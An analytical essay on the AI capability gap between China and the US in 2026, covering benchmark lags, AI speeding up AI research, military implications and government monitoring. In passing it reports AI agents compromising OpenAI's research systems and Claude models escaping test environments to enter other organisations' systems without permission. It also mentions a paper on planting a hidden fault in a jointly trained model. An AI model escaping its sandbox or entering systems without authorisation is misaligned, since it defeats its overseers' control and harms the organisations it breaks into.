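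Planners may care more about when followers will match today's best model than about how long they took to match an earlier American one. Using the trend in Chinese ECI scores, scaling01 forecast that a Chinese developer would match Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The forecast may slightly overstate the lag because it uses K3's lower preliminary score. It is longer than K3's five-month lag mainly because Mythos Preview was ahead of the American trend.

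### Why the figures disagree

The main estimates of 2026 differ by a factor of six, even without the claim that China had caught up entirely.

| Estimate | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open and closed models, ECI | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
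| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| AISI, July | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private tests is probably the most important. A developer can leave public questions in its training data, by accident or on purpose, or train its model heavily on similar tasks. American companies can do this too, so it distorts the comparison only if Chinese companies do it more. Epoch AI thinks that is plausible because open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. Moonshot also ran all its K3 tests at maximum effort. Mowshowitz notes that this usually takes far more computing than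 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol uses in similar tests.

The gap may be wider in real work than even on the private tests. Large American companies have more customers and see more of those customers' problems. All developers, meanwhile, concentrate on tasks that a program can check, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* presents this explanation as speculation, but it would fit the results so far.

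Testing conditions can exaggerate the lag. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often run its models through another company that promises not to keep the data. Faults in that company's setup can lower the score without anyone noticing. American companies may also have seen some of the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and the ARC puzzles pass through each company's servers during testing.

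CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4-Pro itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check for errors, and still found a lag of eight months. AISI did less to get the best performance from open models, and says its results probably understate their ability slightly.

CAISI is not neutral. The White House's AI plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". It is unclear which result would suit it, since a long lead would make American policy look good and a short one would strengthen the case for tighter controls. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reported that V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Outsiders cannot check PortBench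 because it is private, but CAISI's estimate is close to the eight to ten months in *How far behind are open models?*, which had no government backing.

Chinese sources have interests as well. China Daily is state-owned. Moonshot told investors after K3's success that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz cites.

No public index includes models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates its ECI score at about 161. No generally available model scored that high until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. For those two months, the best generally available models were well below what Anthropic already had.

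This hardly changes K3's lag, because OpenAI released a better model than K3 on 5 March. It matters more for judging how soon a follower could match the leader's best work. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but scaling01 suspects that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which may add a month to the true gap.

### The gap in December 2026

The American frontier moved quickly in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave it a record ECI score of 174. Epoch AI's September trend line had pointed to about 168 for that week. The best score rose by 11.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, a rate of about 27 points a year.

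Kimi K3 is still the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's September data, but it is now almost 17 points behind the leaders. At the old rate of 14 points a year, that would be a lag of 14 months. However, American developers passed K3's score in February or early March, which makes the lag nine to ten months as of 5 December. Using dates is more accurate here because the leaders have recently been gaining points about twice as fast as the old rate.

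Even nine to ten months may overstate the gap, because the September data cover only models released up to mid-August. GLM-5.3 came out later that month and could score higher than K3 overall, as it does in comparisons of open models' hacking ability. A Chinese model with 160 points would have been seven and a half to nine months behind in early December. It would have needed to match GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 to be no more than about seven months behind.

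These figures fit the gloomier reports about Chinese AI in late November. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-developing chip technology and the crackdown on distillation. That is close to the eight months calculated earlier for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and all its methods.

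A single release could shorten the lag again. If Z.ai released its delayed GLM-5.5 by the end of the year and it scored as high as Fable 5 did in June, China would be about six or seven months behind.

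## What a lead of a few months is worth

In most industries, a company that is six months behind its competitor can still do well. For six months to settle the balance of power between states, three things would have to happen. First, AI would take over much of the work of AI research, speeding up the leader's progress. The follower, with weaker models and fewer chips, would then speed up less and fall further behind. Finally, the leader would turn its better AI into military or economic power before the follower could catch up.

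In *Situational Awareness*, the best-known version of this argument, Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He compared the likely result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in about 100 hours. But he had in mind a lead of one to three years, and China was less than a year behind throughout 2026. On his argument, a lead of less than a year would be decisive only if a few months of progress became worth as much as many years are now.

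### How the same lag becomes a larger gap

Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level six months later. When the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, the follower is 7 points behind. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the gap grows to 14 points. This takes six months, because during that time the follower is still repeating the leader's progress from before the speed-up.

The leader starts at 160 points in the table, which also shows a follower that stays at the old pace because it lacks the AI or the chips to go faster.

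| Time since the speed-up | Leader | Follower with a constant six-month lag | Follower at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 160 | 153 (7 behind) | 153 (7 behind) |
| 3 months | 167 | 156.5 (10.5 behind) | 156.5 (10.5 behind) |
| 6 months | 174 | 160 (14 behind) | 160 (14 behind) |
| 12 months | 188 | 174 (14 behind) | 167 (21 behind) |

After a year, the follower at the old pace is nine months behind, and it loses another six months every year after that.

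Between June and November 2026, the best score rose at close to the doubled pace, about 27 points a year, although that rate comes from only two models. Fourteen points is a little more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out ten months apart. A gap of that size matters a great deal for tasks that only the better model can do, but very little for tasks that both already do well.

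### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI has published the most direct figures. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks its agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they give the agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

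These percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) indicates what was left for people to do. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

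A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why the remaining human work matters so much. If agents take over a share f of the work and do it s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by:

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If agents did half the work ten times as fast, research would go 1.8 times as fast. If they did 90% of the work at that speed, research would go 5.3 times as fast, and people would spend more than half the total time on the remaining 10%. These estimates assume that the work is done one step at a time and that there are always enough chips for experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

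OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30%, which implies that a team with agents and 70 chips would do about as well as a team without agents and 100 chips. That gain is useful but small compared with the tenfold difference in compute between the leaders and some followers.

METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate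 falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller acceleration, it alone raised the pace to about 1.3 times its earlier level.

Large-scale reasoning training could also explain Anthropic's acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each show a single doubling of pace. OpenAI's came in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and could be a later effect of the same kind of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers some support, finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models.

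The two explanations have different consequences for a follower. It can copy reasoning training, as DeepSeek did within months of OpenAI's o1, more easily than it can copy a speed-up that comes from having the world's best assistant for AI researchers.

### What the pretraining figures add

The OpenAI pretraining figures that Cotra and Denain analysed look more dramatic. They cover 13 models' predictions of unseen code from OpenAI's own codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the correct next word fragment. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct fragment rose by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year after it.

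This does not show that AI caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI solved its pretraining problem, applied a backlog of human ideas, and then used computing power it had already built up. That would explain a sudden jump without much help from AI, and progress would not continue at the same rate.

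Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December, but he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has broken its earlier trend, while the ECI and another broad index have stayed on theirs. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use longer answers. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is therefore very far from a sevenfold change in the pace of useful progress.

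### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A doubling of speed would widen a six-month lag by 7 points, which is serious but not overwhelming. The more extreme forecasts depend on each improvement in AI bringing further improvements. Suppose one point of improvement speeds up research enough to bring another r points. Those bring r² more, and so on, and the total is:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

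If r is 0.5, the original gain doubles, and if r is 0.9, it grows tenfold. If r reaches 1, the total gain has no limit, and progress keeps accelerating until something else, most likely chips, runs short.

Nobody has measured r. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, regards METR's findings as a moderate reason to expect such an explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that if research has already doubled in speed without running out of computing power, some economists overestimated how much bottlenecks limit research. He still thinks a shortage of compute could slow research later, and considers the explosion far from inevitable. Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its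 own successors, less than a year away.

Tests of AI's ability to innovate without people are less impressive so far. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a new Epoch AI benchmark. AI is clearly helping the leaders, and judging by the figures above, it has probably made their research between a third faster and nearly twice as fast, but we don't yet know whether that help will compound.

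### Who gets the faster research

The leaders sell the same kind of agents they use, and followers buy them through resellers or download open models, so a follower gets some of the speed-up too. If a follower were seven months behind OpenAI, its October agents would be about as good as OpenAI's were in March. They would finish 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided instead of 46%, assuming that OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% came entirely from better agents. The gap would be a real handicap, but the follower's research would still be faster than it was a year earlier.

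Chips matter more than access to the agents. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, four times as much as in mid-August. If 250 researchers each used that much on 250 days a year, the bill would be $150 million, slightly more than MiniMax spent on all its research computing in the year that Denain and Wu measured. A Chinese company would pay much less by running a cheap model of its own, but its agents would be weaker, and running them would take chips away from its experiments.

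More computing power may also help the leader get more out of new methods. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that the same is true of many past improvements.

AI-driven research could therefore plausibly help the leader pull away. China's lag widened in late 2026, which is consistent with this, but tighter limits on distillation and chips would also have widened it, as would the lack of a major Chinese release since August.

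### From better AI to military power

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even a large lead in AI would let one major power defeat another. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by far stronger countries.

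To escape this threat, a leader in AI would have to destroy or block nearly every weapon the other side has. Fearon argues that if AI could break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, the other side could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI could design a perfect missile shield, the other side could smuggle small bombs into the country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A surprise attack on hidden and mobile missiles would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. AI could improve simulations of the attack, but the attacker would have no good way to know whether to trust them.

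Physical and human limits also slow the work of putting an idea into use. Suppose AI finds a better way to coordinate swarms of drones in combat. People must still build factories, train soldiers, settle arguments between departments and make thousands of small decisions. Six months is very little time for this. By the time the new weapon reached the troops, a follower might have copied the model that designed it, though the follower would then have to do the same work itself.

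Fearon's argument is convincing about conquest, but it doesn't rule out smaller gains. A state might use better AI to win a limited war or to pressure a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that nuclear powers can still fight, and lists Taiwan among the places where they might. He compares the two sides in such a crisis to bidders in an auction, where the side that cares more can accept a higher risk of nuclear war. Better drones would help the leading state on the battlefield, but they wouldn't remove that risk.

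Computer hacking is the clearest case in which a few months could be enough, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A state with the head start that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's partners could have kept the flaws it found secret and used them to break into its rivals' networks. That access can outlast the lead. But defenders with the same model can find and fix the flaws, and an attacker cannot be sure beforehand how much damage its break-ins would do in a war.

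Leaders' beliefs may matter as much as the facts. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to act first even if no such attack is possible. A short lead could therefore endanger the country that has it, particularly if that country calls the lead decisive. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects come from the same fear.

### How fast a lead spreads, and who uses it best

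Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, argued more broadly against lasting leads in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity, which have many uses and are not themselves weapons. He expected technology that companies develop for civilian customers to spread quickly, giving the first army to adopt it only a short advantage. He expected slower spread for military uses with no civilian market, as with stealth aircraft.

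The record since then mostly supports Horowitz. Private companies built the frontier models, and rivals matched them within months by relying on commercial openness, such as publication and the sale of access. But he was writing before anyone needed hundreds of thousands of chips to use AI on a large scale, and the capacity to run the models has spread more slowly than the models themselves.

Horowitz also stresses that armed forces have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. The aircraft carrier, which he had studied earlier, is an example. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the Japanese and American navies were making better use of carriers in large attacks.

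Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University applies a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, which can take decades, than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, spread machine-made, interchangeable parts across its industries, and became the leading economy. Ding thinks people overestimate China's technological power because they look at its inventions and overlook its weaker record of spreading them.

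If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, a six-month lead in invention hardly matters to national power, because a country could lose many times that through slow adoption. But unlike steam engines and machine tools, AI could help design its successors and write the software and training manuals that its users need. That might shorten the decades that adoption used to take, though probably not to months, given Fearon's point about organisations.

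Customers already pay a great deal for a short lead. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading developers, even though the Chinese models are cheaper and less than a year behind. Some of the difference comes from trust, marketing and limited access to foreign customers. But Airbnb and DoorDash have shown that many tasks do not need the best model, so the leaders' income depends on continuing to find tasks that do.

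### What armed forces have done with acquired models

Public evidence about the Chinese military consists mostly of research and procurement requests. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads, examined more than 9,000 of these requests. The requests show what military units want from AI, including help with command, surveillance and targeting, but not whether suppliers delivered it or whether it worked. A request may even be a sign that the unit still lacks the capability.

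*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 (Cheung, of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank). In one, members of a military unit that may belong to the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles, trained small models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These summarised computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5. In another, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They had an OpenAI model write eight answers to each question, corrected the weak ones by hand and used the results to improve their own model.

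Cheung writes that China's security forces and military are already using distilled models or have proposals to do so, but the only evidence he presents is papers. Several of these are less relevant than they appear. One is about planting a hidden fault in a model that many computers train together, and another reviews ways of getting round models' refusals. Both involve distillation, but neither shows anyone copying an American model for military use. Cheung concludes that distillation's role in Chinese AI is not decisive. He also points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the military may now be able to do more than these papers show.

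Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents in August 2026. Such documents can show that researchers are interested in a military use, and sometimes that a prototype worked, but they seldom show that soldiers have the system. The same limit applied in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers with links to China's Academy of Military Science had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into ChatBIT, a system for answering military questions. Their paper did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

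In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had launched a combat-support vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. The vehicle existed, but its launch doesn't prove that an army unit has bought it or can rely on it in battle.

There is better evidence of real use in hacking. TeamT5 found that groups linked to the Chinese state attacked more often after adopting open models. A hacking group can start using a downloaded model within days, while an army has to test equipment and train people first.

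American forces have to adopt AI too, although they can buy the best models directly. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A contract is stronger evidence than a request, but it is still little evidence of how well the armed forces use the product. If the Pentagon takes two years to put a model into general use, a rival that is eight months behind but takes only one year will have an equivalent model in service four months earlier.

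### Whether China is racing for human-level AI

An American race to human-level AI makes more sense if China is racing toward it too, and some Chinese companies clearly are. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to "artificial superintelligence" in September 2025. These statements, like similar American ones, may be partly intended to attract investors and staff.

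The government has put more emphasis on the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government could meet these targets with models a year behind the best, provided they were cheap and reliable. Its emphasis may be changing, as Epoch AI sees signs of a turn towards AGI in the latest Five-Year Plan.

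Beijing's actions are probably better evidence of what it expects from AGI than its plans are. It restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025, when its developers were short of computing power. It lets its best companies publish their models' weights, and lets a dozen or so of them split a limited supply of chips. A state that expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power would be more likely to buy every chip it could, concentrate them in one or two projects and keep the results secret.

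The same actions have other possible explanations. A patient rival might accept slower progress now to build chip factories that the United States cannot cut off. A secret project would not appear in public plans, although it would be hard to supply a very large one with chips unnoticed. Beijing could also change its mind quickly, now that Chinese officials can read evidence published by OpenAI and METR that AI is speeding up AI research.

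Current evidence suggests that Chinese companies want to build AGI, while the Chinese government mainly wants AI to be widely used and the country to be independent of foreign suppliers. If that is right, an American crash programme meant to beat China to AGI could persuade the Chinese government to start racing for it.

### Racing under state direction

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Private companies already spend far more than any government programme has, so money is not an obvious reason for one. But a state could help in other ways, such as approving power plants faster, protecting the work better against spies and using its authority to combine several companies' chips.

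In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, and reaching AGI quickly would shorten it. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disagrees because he thinks speed encourages companies and states to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, so it would not hold if a government ran a secret project.

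Leaks weaken the case for racing further, because the leader's work also contributes to its rival's progress. In the earlier example with a constant six-month lag, doubling the pace puts the leader 14 points higher after a year than it would otherwise have been, and the follower 7 points higher. After two years, the leader is 28 points higher and the follower 21.

Whether racing is worthwhile depends on what the leader fears. If it cares only about staying ahead, racing still helps, because the gap has doubled from 7 points to 14. If it fears what a rival, or a terrorist with a downloaded model, could do at a certain level of capability, racing helps them reach that level sooner. Fearon thinks the second danger is greater, since AI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons that great powers have little need of.

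The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent. The United States began it largely out of fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. Soviet spies were already taking its results. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but in that time it could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

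### Withholding the best models

A leader can try to keep its advantage by using its best model internally and selling a weaker one. Followers then cannot distil the best model, but it can still speed up the leader's research. Anthropic has done something like this with Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers. Withholding works best against the cheap, legal or semi-legal routes that followers use most. It does not stop theft, and employees who leave still take ideas with them.

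Withholding a model is expensive for a company that depends on sales. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so losing even a fifth of it for six months would cost nearly $7 billion. If a domestic competitor released an equally good model while Anthropic withheld its own, Anthropic would lose the money and followers would distil the competitor's model instead. Withholding therefore works much better if all the leading companies do it, or if the government compensates them.

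Withholding the newest models also leaves customers and defenders without the best tools, and leaves rivals guessing about what the leader has. Kreps's worry about a long period of uncertainty applies here, because a rival that sees only last year's models may relax or assume the worst.

A lead can also let a company slow down and still stay ahead. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A pause that long would use up about a tenth of a five-month lead over the nearest foreign rival. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has also called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

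OpenAI's experience also suggests that restricting one model does not slow a whole company much. In August it moved its Astra model into more secure research systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. A leader that wanted to use part of its lead for caution would have to decide what to do with the chips it freed.

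### Competing on adoption

The remaining choice is to assume that models will leak within months and try to use them better than anyone else. For a government, this means training staff, buying software faster, connecting it to useful data and repairing weak computer systems before attackers have the same tools. This is close to what China is attempting with its "AI Plus" plan and what Ding recommends in his history.

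Leaks do little damage to a strategy of putting AI into widespread use, because a rival that copies the model does not get the leader's trained workforce, reorganised hospitals or patched networks. The strategy is also useful whether or not China is racing for AGI. A country with many more chips would also have an advantage, since widespread use takes a lot of inference.

Adoption is a poor strategy if AI begins to accelerate AI research. A country that had spent its time deploying older models could then face a rival whose AI was improving too quickly for anyone to copy. Advocates of adoption are betting that limits on chips, factories and human organisations will keep such an acceleration slow enough to respond to. They can hedge that bet without joining an all-out race by protecting model weights and chip supplies and by keeping at least one developer at the frontier. Private companies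 in the United States are already paying for frontier development. Adoption may be the only one of these strategies that a country without a frontier developer can afford.

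## How governments can watch AI development

A government that follows AI only through public releases learns about each advance late. For about two months in early 2026, anyone who judged American AI by the models on sale underestimated it, because Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The delay does more harm when progress is fast, and governments also need time to respond. An export rule or a military programme can easily take a year to prepare, and in 2026 China was never a full year behind. A government that starts work when a rival releases a model may finish after the rival has moved on to its next one.

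Governments need to watch unreleased models at home, projects abroad, and leaks between the two. Unreleased American models determine how capable a stolen model could be, leaks determine how soon a rival gets one, and the rival's chip supply determines how widely it could use it. American intelligence agencies may spy on foreign companies but face strict legal limits on collecting information about Americans, so the government knows about American companies' unreleased models mainly because the companies choose to tell it. The companies are also usually the first to notice leaks, because the suspicious accounts and copied files are on their own systems.

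### What each signal can reveal

New data centres give the longest warning, because they take a year or more to build and large ones are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and analysts can combine the images with power contracts and planning records to estimate how many chips a site could hold. This evidence does not show what the chips are used for. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Arnold suggests that American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service.

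Small projects are easy to miss altogether. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have taken about 57 days of continuous running. If that cluster used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's fleet, it would draw about 2.3 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Customs records, manufacturers' accounts and resale prices can reveal a growing chip supply months before anyone releases a model trained on those chips. Smuggling makes the figures for China imprecise. The November export rule may give Washington a better view of Chinese computing abroad, since honest suppliers must now apply for a licence before they equip a large data centre for a Chinese company. But a developer can switch the same chips between serving customers and training models, so a purchase does not show how it plans to use them.

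Governments can learn about a developer's plans from its hiring. A company that recruits chip designers probably intends to design chips, and it may start recruiting a year or more before it has anything to show. But job advertisements can exaggerate a company's ambitions, and a secret project would recruit privately.

Scientific papers explain a rival's methods, but they often appear after the model and include only what the developer wants to share. Sometimes a lack of papers is more informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Szilard had wanted the silence to keep Germany from learning about the research, but it alerted the Soviet Union. Silence is a weaker signal in AI because American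 companies now routinely hide their methods from commercial competitors.

Tests of released models are the most accurate signal, but they arrive later than the others. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro were a useful check on the company's own results, but CAISI published them after the model was available. Such tests also cannot measure models that developers keep private.

Company disclosures can cover private models. OpenAI's figures on pretraining and on its research agents let outsiders see that development inside the company may be accelerating. Accident reports also show what models can do in tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have reported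 similar incidents. But companies mostly choose what to disclose. They may exaggerate their progress to attract investors, or hide it from competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

Only secret intelligence is likely to reveal a rival's unreleased model directly, perhaps while the rival is still training it. But the rival can feed spies false information, and Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress this way. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, although American analysts can learn plenty from China's open models. A spy who can report on a training run can often copy the method too, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

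Arnold also wants governments to track a second "big three" alongside chips, computing power and data centres: new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, from 2 to 50 times a year, supports his view. An analyst who knew only that range and had a perfect count of a rival's chips would still be unsure of the rival's effective computing power by a factor of 25 after one year.

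### Whether warning worked for DeepSeek and Kimi K3

DeepSeek made its progress public well before markets reacted. It released a preview of its reasoning model, R1, in November 2024. In late December it published V3 with a report that gave the number of chips and the cost of the final training run. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and technology shares did not fall sharply until a week later.

Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations still professed surprise, according to *The Cipher Brief*, a security publication quoted by Arnold. It inferred that the intelligence agencies had not followed up their initial research with a warning. The agencies may instead have given a classified warning that busy officials ignored. Either way, the information was public, since anyone could have read DeepSeek's report in December. Somebody needed to understand it, explain why it mattered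 and get a minister or president to listen.

Kimi K3 should have been less of a surprise. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025. From 2023 to 2025, China was seven months behind on average. A forecast based on that lag would have had the best Chinese model of mid-July 2026 matching the best American model of mid-December 2025. K3 matched the American frontier of February or early March 2026, two to three months better than the forecast but well within the range of earlier lags.

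The joint British and American test came out a week after K3's announcement, whereas governments took much longer to make sense of R1. The test showed that the United States still led, at least in hacking, despite claims that it had lost its lead. But there is no public evidence that any agency predicted K3's abilities. A test after release is also too late to stop a dangerous open-weight model from spreading. To act before release, governments would have needed access to K3 or a good forecast of its abilities.

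### Who does the watching

CAISI and AISI do most of the public testing. Both examine released Chinese models and, by agreement with the developers, some Western models before release. Neither can legally force a company to hand over a model.

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave American intelligence agencies a formal role in assessing AI models in June 2026. It instructed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

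Thirty days is useful for repairing software but short for planning. If the order had been in force when Anthropic was preparing Mythos Preview, the government would have gained access in March at the earliest, after Anthropic's own staff had started using the model. The test also covers only hacking. A model that was much better at AI research but no better at breaking into computers could avoid designation, although the two skills have tended to improve together.

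The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee looks further ahead. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set it up by April 2026. It must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, examine how rivals such as China and Russia are developing and using AI, and propose how the armed forces should adopt advanced systems while keeping people able to override them. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Of all the official bodies, it comes closest to having the job of warning about AGI, but the act gives it no power to inspect private companies' models.

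The newest body is the "AI Force", which President Trump announced on Truth Social on 19 September. He compared it to the Space Force, the military branch created in his first term. *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (Pantazi, 2026) reports that the post gave few details about the Force's work, budget or place in government. Trump promised not to hinder the industry's growth and said existing criminal and civil law was enough to deal with "BAD" behaviour. *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (ABC News, 2026) notes that a new military branch would need an act of Congress.

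On 4 October Trump named the leaders of a much smaller body, the Super Intelligence Force, which appears to be the same project. Five days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no budget and no legal authority. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the Force must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities. Its report is due in February 2027, about the same time as the Pentagon committee's.

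When the Force started work, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has no legal means of its own to enforce this, but Ferguson's FTC has some. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and it can compel companies to produce documents. The investigation might uncover more than voluntary reports do. It could also make outside evaluators less willing to look inside AI companies, because METR is one of the few that have done so.

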